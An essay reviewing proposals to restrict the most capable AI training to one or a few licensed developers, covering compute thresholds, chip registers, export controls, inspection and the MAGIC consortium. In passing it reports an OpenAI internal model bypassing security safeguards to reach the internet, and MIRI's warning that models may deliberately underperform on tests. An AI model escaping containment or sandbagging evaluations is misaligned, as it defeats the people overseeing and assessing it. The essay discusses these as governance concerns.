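# Proposals to License the Most Capable AI to a Few Developers

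## What it means to license the most capable AI to a few developers

Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and legislators have published plans to ban the most advanced kind of AI development for everyone except one laboratory or a handful of companies. The exception would be a licence, which an authority grants on conditions and can revoke. The laboratory, company or consortium that has one is a licence holder. A scheme with a single licence holder worldwide is a licensed monopoly, and one with a small number is a licensed oligopoly. These schemes mostly exclude ordinary AI. Even *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would let only one institution in the world build advanced systems, exempts medical imaging and fraud detection.

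To license the most capable AI, a government has to tell advanced work from ordinary work, preferably before the work is complete. The usual method is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), explains why. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which computers adjust them repeatedly so that the network scores better at its task. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. More training compute has tended to produce a more capable model, so regulators can use it as a proxy for danger, which nobody can yet measure directly.

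A threshold is a level of compute or capability at which a stricter rule begins to apply. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP for theirs. The top tier is everything above a scheme's highest threshold, which the scheme either reserves for a few developers or forbids.

"Frontier" is a looser word. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Adam Conner applies it to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and notes that this makes it a moving benchmark. A fixed FLOP threshold can therefore leave models in the top tier after they are no longer at the frontier, and more developers will cross it as chips get cheaper.

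Most of the planners are worried about AI more capable than today's most advanced systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People disagree a good deal about the exact definition of AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Aguirre defines it as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that combined all three but cost more to run than the people it replaced would be AGI under Aguirre's definition but not MacAskill's, so whether a law against AGI covered it could depend on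 which definition the drafters chose.

### Why the frontier already belongs to a handful

The list of frontier developers is already short without a licensing law. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its median figures are about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are rough, and the 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, so the order at the top is uncertain. The growth is clearer, with OpenAI's capacity rising about seventeenfold in two years. The company has committed to spend some $50 billion on compute in 2026, which few organisations can match.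 Conner puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator would thus have two short lists to work from, one of users and one of owners. It would need to oversee the owners as well as the users because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, which leaves plenty of hardware on which others could try to build the most capable AI.

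### Four legal forms

If a company plans a training run above the threshold, what it is allowed to do depends on which of four kinds of rule is in force.

The mildest requirement is registration. The company tells a public authority what it intends to train, and perhaps reports as the work goes on, but it doesn't need approval and could start training the day after it files.

The next option is an open licence, available to any qualified applicant. A company needs the authority's consent, but the authority publishes its conditions and must consent if the company meets them. One condition might be a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated use. The company could start as soon as it had met the conditions, however many rivals had already met them.

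A reserved licence goes to one developer or a few, with the number set as part of the scheme's design. A company without a licence could not carry out a training run above the threshold, however good its safety evidence was. It could stay below the threshold or look for work as a contractor to a licence holder.

A ban forbids everyone from doing top-tier work, so no one holds a licence. Companies could train only smaller models.

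Real bills mix these forms. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is named as a ban, but Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it as a permit system. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced. A licensing rule can also become a de facto ban, without any change to its text, if in practice no applicant can meet its conditions. A halt is separate from these rules. It is an agreed stop to top-tier work by those doing it, and developers or governments could agree to one under any of the four rules.

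It also matters which step the licence covers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including access for foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the company switched the models off for every user worldwide. The order controlled who could use these existing models and did not affect whether Anthropic could train them, whereas the plans for a reserved top tier would mostly require a licence before training.

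### Why reserve the top tier at all

The main reason for acting so early is that some dangers may arise during training. Hausenloy and colleagues think a check on the finished model comes too late, because a system may improve quickly while it trains. They point out that governments do not wait for somebody to engineer a biological weapon before they control it. They want constant oversight of training and the means to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. An incident at OpenAI, which no check at release could have caught, supports their concern. In September 2026 an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

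Still, the incident supports inspecting training, which an inspector can do at ten companies as well as at one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November 2026 that would require risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and would let the government block models it deemed unsafe. None of the measures listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* would cap the number of companies. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude from the need for early oversight that there should be a single facility, but that conclusion requires a further premise.

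One argument for licensing only a few developers is that competition discourages safety measures. A developer that stops to test loses ground to one that does not, and a system with firm limits on what it can do tends to be less useful and sell less well. Hausenloy and colleagues call this a "safety tax". *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, proposes the same single laboratory along with a worldwide cap on compute. The cap is meant to let the laboratory study dangerous systems without having to race competitors. MacAskill sees similar value in a monopoly, even a short one, because a developer with no close rival could pause for a few months at a time at the most dangerous stage.

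Evidence is mixed on how much caution hurts a developer's competitive position. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Anthropic, however, delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks without any law requiring it to, though six weeks is not long. Common standards would spread the burden of caution without reducing the number of developers. But developers would still be rewarded for getting furthest above the minimum, and on that point the case for a monopoly seems stronger. That case is weaker for competition between states. MacAskill concedes that the coalition of democracies he favours is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that racing or conflict could follow.

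Large-scale training needs great numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Aguirre stresses that only a handful of companies make these chips, and Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud providers already track the size of the runs they host. A reserved licence simplifies inspection, because any very large run outside the known sites is a violation and inspectors have no rival's paperwork to assess. This saves less work than it appears to, since inspectors still have to watch all the compute that does not belong to the licence holder. The method also depends on FLOP remaining a good guide to capability. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so Hausenloy and colleagues accept that their threshold would have to come down over time, which would bring more and smaller sites under watch.

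### Why others prefer an open licence or a ban

One argument against licensing only a few developers concerns who would get the licences. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a June 2026 statement from the International Center for Law & Economics, Kristian Stout warned that even a voluntary government review of frontier models could turn into a gatekeeping regime that favours incumbents, slows innovation and gives future administrations too much leverage over developers. If that worry is fair for a voluntary review, it is much more serious for a licence designed to go to only a few. Conner fears that a president could show favouritism by holding back one company's model and approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. He still favours regulation, and wants Congress to write clear rules, with mandatory disclosure and access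 to the courts.

Some of the doubts come from people who have proposed such plans. MacAskill lists concentration and abuse of power, along with reduced innovation, as drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private development, and he is not confident that the benefits outweigh them. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single group. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure than one.

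People who want a ban object instead that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, so choosing the maker carefully does not help much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes this view. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its AI governance research recommends that countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development everywhere, and then probably use it for a long halt. MIRI rejects a US national project because it would race towards superintelligence before anyone could control the result. That objection has less force against an international laboratory with no rival and orders to go slowly. But MIRI also warns that models may deliberately underperform on tests, in which case even a patient licence holder could not be sure when it was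 safe to go on. Aguirre would also close off AGI and superintelligence and put the effort into powerful tools that people control, leaving any later reversal to humanity as a whole.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against a ban in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of builders grows, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that a stop or pause is infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits of AI are great. The surveillance objection is almost as strong against a reserved licence, because a scheme with one licence holder also has to stop everybody else.

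### From 2023 to 2026

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for an international authority over the most powerful projects and mentioned a possible joint government project. The MAGIC paper and *Taking control* followed in October 2023. After the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, Chatham House, the London policy institute, assessed the growing number of calls for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. Aguirre's essay appeared in March 2025, followed eight days later by Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). MIRI's governance team published its case for a halt that May. MacAskill's design for an international project appeared in January 2026. In June the US government began requiring its own approval for frontier models. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence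 until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the plan as a wish list rather than a forecast. By November the Ban Superintelligence Act was gaining support among Democrats in Congress. On 30 November Amodei published his outline for legislation, while OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people.

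## Where the top tier begins and how everyone else is kept below it

Every plan for a reserved or forbidden top tier needs a numerical threshold, and the published figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Hausenloy and colleagues describe two thresholds. If a training run reached the lower "Frontier Threshold", the country where it took place would monitor it more closely, require stricter reporting and audit it regularly. A run that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. They suggest requiring cloud providers to refuse runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which in effect makes that figure the Horizon Threshold, but they give no figure for the Frontier Threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty by one of those colleagues, keeps 10²⁴ as the ceiling and sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹, above which developers would have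 to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would set the same ceiling by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many existing models and nobody can recall them, but governments could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

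Aguirre sets his line a thousand times higher. The worked example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Plan | Training forbidden above | Training supervised or registered above | Chip clusters controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | a lower line, no figure | no figure |
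| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100 chips or equivalent |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s |

Among these proposals, only Aguirre's sets a numerical cap on how fast a system may run, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, alongside a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training. The most capable systems need a great deal of compute to run as well as to train, so a limit on training alone would miss part of the danger. A company with just enough hardware to run a model at the speed cap could switch that hardware to training and reach the training cap in 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That hardware would amount to roughly 100,000 H100 chips in full use, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of 990 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Because the speed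 cap does not enforce the training cap, somebody has to check how the chips are being used.

### Which work each line would cover

By Epoch AI's estimates, both GPT-4 and Grok 4 are above the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold but below 10²⁷. OpenAI used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10²⁶ to train Grok 4. That puts GPT-4 about 20 times over the lower threshold and Grok 4 about 500 times over it, though Grok 4 is only a factor of two below the higher one.

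At 10²⁴ FLOP, a company would need a licence to repeat a training run that OpenAI completed before March 2023. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that line by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10²⁴. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would now cost around $1 million, at the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's estimate of about $490 million for training Grok 4. Epoch AI also counts 33 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where Aguirre would ask only for registration, and another 22 that might be above it. The 33 come from about a dozen developers, including Mistral and Aramco, so even the higher line would cover many more companies than the few frontier laboratories.

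No publicly known model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. A licence requirement at that level would govern only what companies do next, but they may reach it soon. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate going from Grok 4 to 10²⁷ takes about five months. Developers often keep their totals secret, so one may already have reached it. The hardware certainly exists. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) gives that capacity per month, which is enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week.

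"A few licence holders" can therefore mean two different policies. If the line is at 10²⁴, most of today's developers would lose work they already do, and an authority would have to choose who keeps it. If it is at 10²⁷, the licences would go to developers who want to train at a larger scale than anyone is known to have used. The second policy is easier to introduce, but it means accepting the risk from everything below 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose their low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system and they want a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 accepted limits below what they already had and scrapped dozens of large warships as a result.

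Even with an agreed threshold, people could still argue about what to count. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train with shorter ones, so a company could dispute how many of its operations qualify. Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

Keep the Future Human counts compute most broadly. It includes data preparation, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), and the training of any larger model whose output the developer used as training material. The total for a small model copied from a big one therefore includes the big one's total. It leaves out trial runs that people examine and discard, which looks like a serious omission. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, companies use a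 lot of compute on experiments to find the best training method. A company could use many times the cap on such experiments and stay within the rule.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* each year, a compute threshold that starts at *T* must fall to *T* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years to keep blocking the same capability. It must fall tenfold every 1 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years, which is about 2.1 years if *r* = 3 and about 1.3 years if *r* = 6.

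Nobody knows *r* with any precision. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the line would have to fall tenfold in under seven months. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design that made modern language models possible, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at 3 times a year.

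Better algorithms would erode the lower compute thresholds first. In MIRI's draft, the threshold for forbidden runs is a hundred times the one below which runs go unmonitored. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3 times a year, a run of 10²² FLOP would after about 4.2 years produce what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. At 6 times a year, it would do so after about 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips they would leave unmonitored, can complete 10²² FLOP in about a week. This is why they would restrict research on algorithms as well as training, a much more intrusive measure than a limit on data centres. A monopoly could also speed up the erosion. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if their proposed laboratory found a way to match existing capability with smaller models, others could use the method to make the largest models much stronger, so they want its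 research vetted before anyone shares it.

All four plans let someone change the threshold, though at different speeds. Miotti would have the treaty's members review it at least once a year, which suits a threefold annual gain but would be far too slow for a sixtyfold one. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. In Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

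A regulator that reviewed every model above the threshold would also soon want to raise it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and about 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited or historically important. The number of developers would be smaller, because some would have several models. If the threshold rose with the frontier, the number to review would stay manageable, since Epoch AI expects only about 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But the public would then get access to stronger systems every year. A reserved licence avoids some of this difficulty, because the authority reviews only a few developers, however many want to enter. The authority still has to keep out all the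 others, whose number grows each year.

### Triggers based on what a system can do

Since compute is only a stand-in for danger, the obvious alternative is to base the rule on capability. Aguirre does this in part. He sorts systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means a system can carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much human supervision, or that somebody could easily make it do so. Strong generality means it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and learns new ones well. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

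A system strong in none of the three is RT-0, and each strength moves it up one tier. In the examples from Keep the Future Human, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, which makes it RT-1. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has expert-level intelligence but no generality. MuZero, a game-playing system from the same company, counts as both general and intelligent, which makes it RT-2. A system strong in all three is RT-3, and a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts.

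RT-4 has a compute trigger instead. It covers "any model that also exceeds" either of the two caps, and work on these models would stay prohibited until governments agreed to lift the caps. The word "also" leaves some doubt about whether RT-4 would include a huge but narrow model. It probably would, because the pause Aguirre proposes as a first step would apply to every run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

The MuZero example suggests how much the result depends on judgement. A program that plays board games and Atari games is general compared with earlier game programs, but few people would call it more general, or more worrying, than GPT-4. The autonomy test has a different weakness, because it covers what somebody could easily make a system do. Adding ordinary software that lets a chatbot use tools and work through a long task might move the chatbot from RT-2 to RT-3 without further training, possibly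 after its developer had registered it in the lower tier.

The deeper problem is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. For this reason, Scher and colleagues limit compute, though they would rather limit capability. Miotti would combine the two approaches and ban human-level AI at any level of compute, so a developer below the compute threshold couldn't know in advance whether its next training run was legal. Testing a finished model is also hard because, as Barnett notes, benchmarks often miss important capabilities and scores are difficult to turn into a level of risk.

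Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Opus 4 used 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total. By that estimate, a threshold of 3×10²⁶ FLOP would have required a licence for Grok 4 but not for Opus 4. When Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict a model's training compute, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute and capability are therefore related, but too loosely to settle cases near the threshold.

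Compute still seems the better trigger for a reserved tier. A rule that forbids nearly everyone from doing certain work has to be clear in advance about what it forbids, and a company can calculate a FLOP total before it starts. Capability tests fit better below the threshold, where an authority can examine a finished model and then decide how its developer may use it.

### How governments would keep others below the line

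The simplest way for a company without a licence to train above the threshold is to rent the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues would have each member country order cloud providers to stop any run above the limit. They expect this to need no new monitoring system within a country, because providers already measure their customers' use. The approach works well against a start-up but less well against Google, which is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer and would be policing itself. A customer could also divide a run among several providers, none of which would see the whole. Keep the Future Human proposes that whoever has custody of the hardware report the total computation performed on it to a national database, and later to an international agency as well, which would at least bring the figures together.

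The company could buy chips instead, so governments would also need to know where chips are. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "chip directory", and Miotti would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of chips. Scher and colleagues describe a register in detail. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would find every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), put it in a declared facility and report its location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would still own their chips, and small owners whose chips had been moved to a bigger site could use them remotely.

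Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their own limit of 16 chips falls in that hardest range, but they need it that low because 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Aguirre's limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, requires much less searching. It can be that high only because his training cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, which a cluster just under the limit would need about 32 years to reach. If the cap were lowered to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in twelve days.

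If the company moves to a country outside the agreement, it would face export controls. Hausenloy and colleagues would have members withhold AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them from states that do not sign or do not comply. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally sell each other chips, which would be tracked, but the authority would by default refuse sales to outsiders. Even a member would need the governing council's unanimous consent to buy chip-making machines, since a country might join, build factories and then leave. These controls have a good chance of working while so few firms can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But China is building its own supply chain, and an export ban has little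 effect on a state that can make what it needs. Outsiders could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used it.

Controls inside the chips would cover hardware that had already changed hands. Under Keep the Future Human's example rules, chips in a cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive their requests to compute more and data on their activity. Chapter 8 of the essay (Aguirre 2025) compares this with phones that accept only approved software and become useless to a thief. A chip could also report its location, connect only to other chips on an approved list, or work below a set speed. If the governor grants permission in small amounts, it can turn a model off by not renewing that permission. A reserved licence would suit this system well, since the governor could approve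 large runs for the licence holder and refuse everyone else.

The controls are weakest for chips already in use. Keep the Future Human's example relies on software updates for many of the early controls and new hardware later. Scher and colleagues object that an owner whose chips nobody has located can decline the update. Using estimates from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, they expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state. They therefore want the chips gathered in known places first.

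Inspection has to cover whatever the other measures miss. Scher and colleagues propose continuous checks at declared sites, using on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could repeat a declared computation to check its result. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Members could also demand an inspection at a site they suspected. There are precedents in nuclear regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But AI chips pose a further problem, because enriched uranium is dangerous whatever its owner intends, while the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore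 have to check how the chips are used, which is harder than counting them.

### How governments could lose this ability

All of these measures depend on conditions that may not last. Barnett considers a system much like MIRI's draft, with a compute limit, registered chips and international checks, and identifies fifteen developments that could make it much harder or impossible to run. He also rates how easily governments could undo each one.

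Some obstacles to enforcing a compute limit involve hardware. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, states might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, and military data centres may be closed to foreign inspectors. Better algorithms weaken the limit itself, as does distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors watch. Limits could also become politically impossible if economies come to depend on AI, if AI companies lobby successfully against them, or if the United States and China go to war.

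Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need far less compute, and the development, public release or autonomous spread of what he calls catastrophically dangerous models. These are models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help build models that would, or do either after modification. He thinks governments could more easily reverse a refusal to accept inspections or a failure of chip monitoring. The pattern makes sense because all five concern knowledge or software, which people can easily copy, whereas chips stay where they are installed and governments can change their policies.

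These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he works for an organisation that wants a halt, but his paper includes evidence against the more pessimistic reading. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and he thinks tracking newly made chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. He admits that nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, which makes it hard to test the claim that the window is closing, and he uses the same uncertainty to argue for acting early. He recommends that governments require new chips to verify their location before they will work, discourage direct sales to small buyers in favour of cloud access, and keep chip-making concentrated in a few places. He describes the present costs as relatively small, though a university or start-up that wanted its own machines would not see them that way.

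Barnett's distinction between training and running a model matters most for a licence. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The chip register and the compute limit both rely on training needing many chips. They could keep every unlicensed developer from training a dangerous model without stopping someone from running one stolen from the licence holder. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because training leaves copies on many chips and no one has found a way to prove to other states that all of them are gone. A ban, if it held, would keep such a model from existing, but a reserved licence lets the holder build one, so inspectors would have to check what people run on small clusters as well as what they train on large ones. Barnett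 thinks that may be prohibitively difficult.

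## One permitted laboratory: the Multinational AGI Consortium

The narrowest reserved licence has a single holder for the whole world. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed such a scheme in October 2023, with a holder called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective, meaning that member states would support it together and share its benefits. Exclusivity matters most, because without it MAGIC would be a cautious public laboratory with faster competitors.

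A single international treaty would create MAGIC and give it a monopoly. Member states would ban training runs above a compute limit anywhere else and check that other members did the same. In 2023 the ban would have directly affected few organisations. The proposal cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Researchers outside MAGIC could still do safety work, such as studying how models work internally or trying to prove limits on what a system can do. In one variant, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank" that gives outsiders remote access to computing power and monitors how they use it.

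### How the laboratory would decide to go further

MAGIC would aim to build advanced models as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Its researchers would first experiment on the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant models at the level of GPT-4. They would look for design changes that made a model easier to understand and put known limits on what it could do. Next they would build models that matched existing capabilities and were "provably safe". If that worked, they would slowly expand the models' capabilities. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop building until they had new evidence or a breakthrough.

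The word "provably" is a problem, because nobody knows how to prove that a model like GPT-4 is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof. They concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs but mention two candidates. Cognitive Emulation, a project of Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked, would imitate human reasoning so that people could predict a system's limits. The Open Agency model would separate a system's knowledge of the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that safe human-level systems must be possible, because people are human-level systems and no single person causes human extinction. I doubt that this shows much, since a program, unlike a person, can be copied thousands of times.

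Under a strict reading of the rule, MAGIC could stay at the second step for decades, with a research staff and no new models. The authors presumably hoped for better, since they call their aim "careful stewardship" and deny wanting absolute prohibition. But they do not say who would judge the proof. Without rivals, MAGIC would have less reason to hurry, yet its member governments, waiting for the medical and economic benefits that persuaded them to join, might press it to accept weaker evidence.

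The rule also becomes less cautious the longer governments wait to adopt it, because it starts from whatever capability already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute to train as GPT-4. A MAGIC founded now would begin its experiments with much stronger models than its designers had in mind.

### Security and the choice of site

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its computers would use specialised, encrypted hardware with no connection to the internet. Guards would patrol the site, and cameras and biometric locks would control access. Scientists would work on separate parts of the project so that few people knew all of it. They would accept strict background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and non-compete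 clauses that kept them from similar projects after they left.

These precautions address a real danger, since a thief who stole a model's weights could run it on a few chips. As evidence that such secrecy can work, the proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to the proposal, the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is a poor example because, although the project hid its work from the public for three years, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave details of the bomb's design in 1945 to the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted to copy it.

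The authors want a neutral, secure site and suggest Singapore, citing its technological expertise, technocratic government, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. However, Singapore has little land or electricity to spare for very large data centres. Any single site also gives its host, or a stronger state that could put pressure on the host, a chance to seize the only advanced AI laboratory in the world.

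### What members would give up and receive

A state that joined MAGIC would give up the right to let its own companies work on the most capable AI. In return, it would have a say in the direction of AI and a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project with an initial coalition, which would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could join. They think membership would appeal to poorer states, which have little influence over large technology companies and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI.

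They expect the first benefits to come from narrow systems that solve particular scientific problems, as AlphaFold did for protein structures. After checking that a result was safe to release, MAGIC could give it to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and could automate a large share of paid work. The members would then have to divide the profits. The proposal calls for an equitable division but offers no formula, although a country's share of these profits would matter far more to it than access to a scientific database.

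Joining the treaty would not guarantee a country a place in the laboratory. The proposal acknowledges that a worldwide staff is harder to keep secure, so it calls for broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. Most members would therefore have to trust work they could not see. The plan includes no voting rule, so it is unclear whether a small state, or even China, could stop an expansion it thought unsafe.

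### The limits its authors admit

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a monopoly could slow research, partly because secrecy would hold back useful work. Their fallback is the network of fewer than ten laboratories, each of which would set its own scientific direction. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the idea. Researchers could mostly stay where they were, because they could use the hardware remotely.

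This fallback would turn the licensed monopoly into an oligopoly, with about as many laboratories as there are companies now at or near the frontier. The remaining differences from today's industry would be public control and an end to commercial competition, though independently directed laboratories might still compete for money, staff and credit. Each extra site would also be another target for theft.

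The paper also states that it does not examine whether such a treaty is politically feasible. It only sketches a possible route, in which the United States and a small group of other countries impose national moratoriums that later become the basis for a treaty. It cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as a precedent. But manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to a substitute, whereas MAGIC would have companies stop before anybody has built the safer kind of AI meant to replace their products.

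### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

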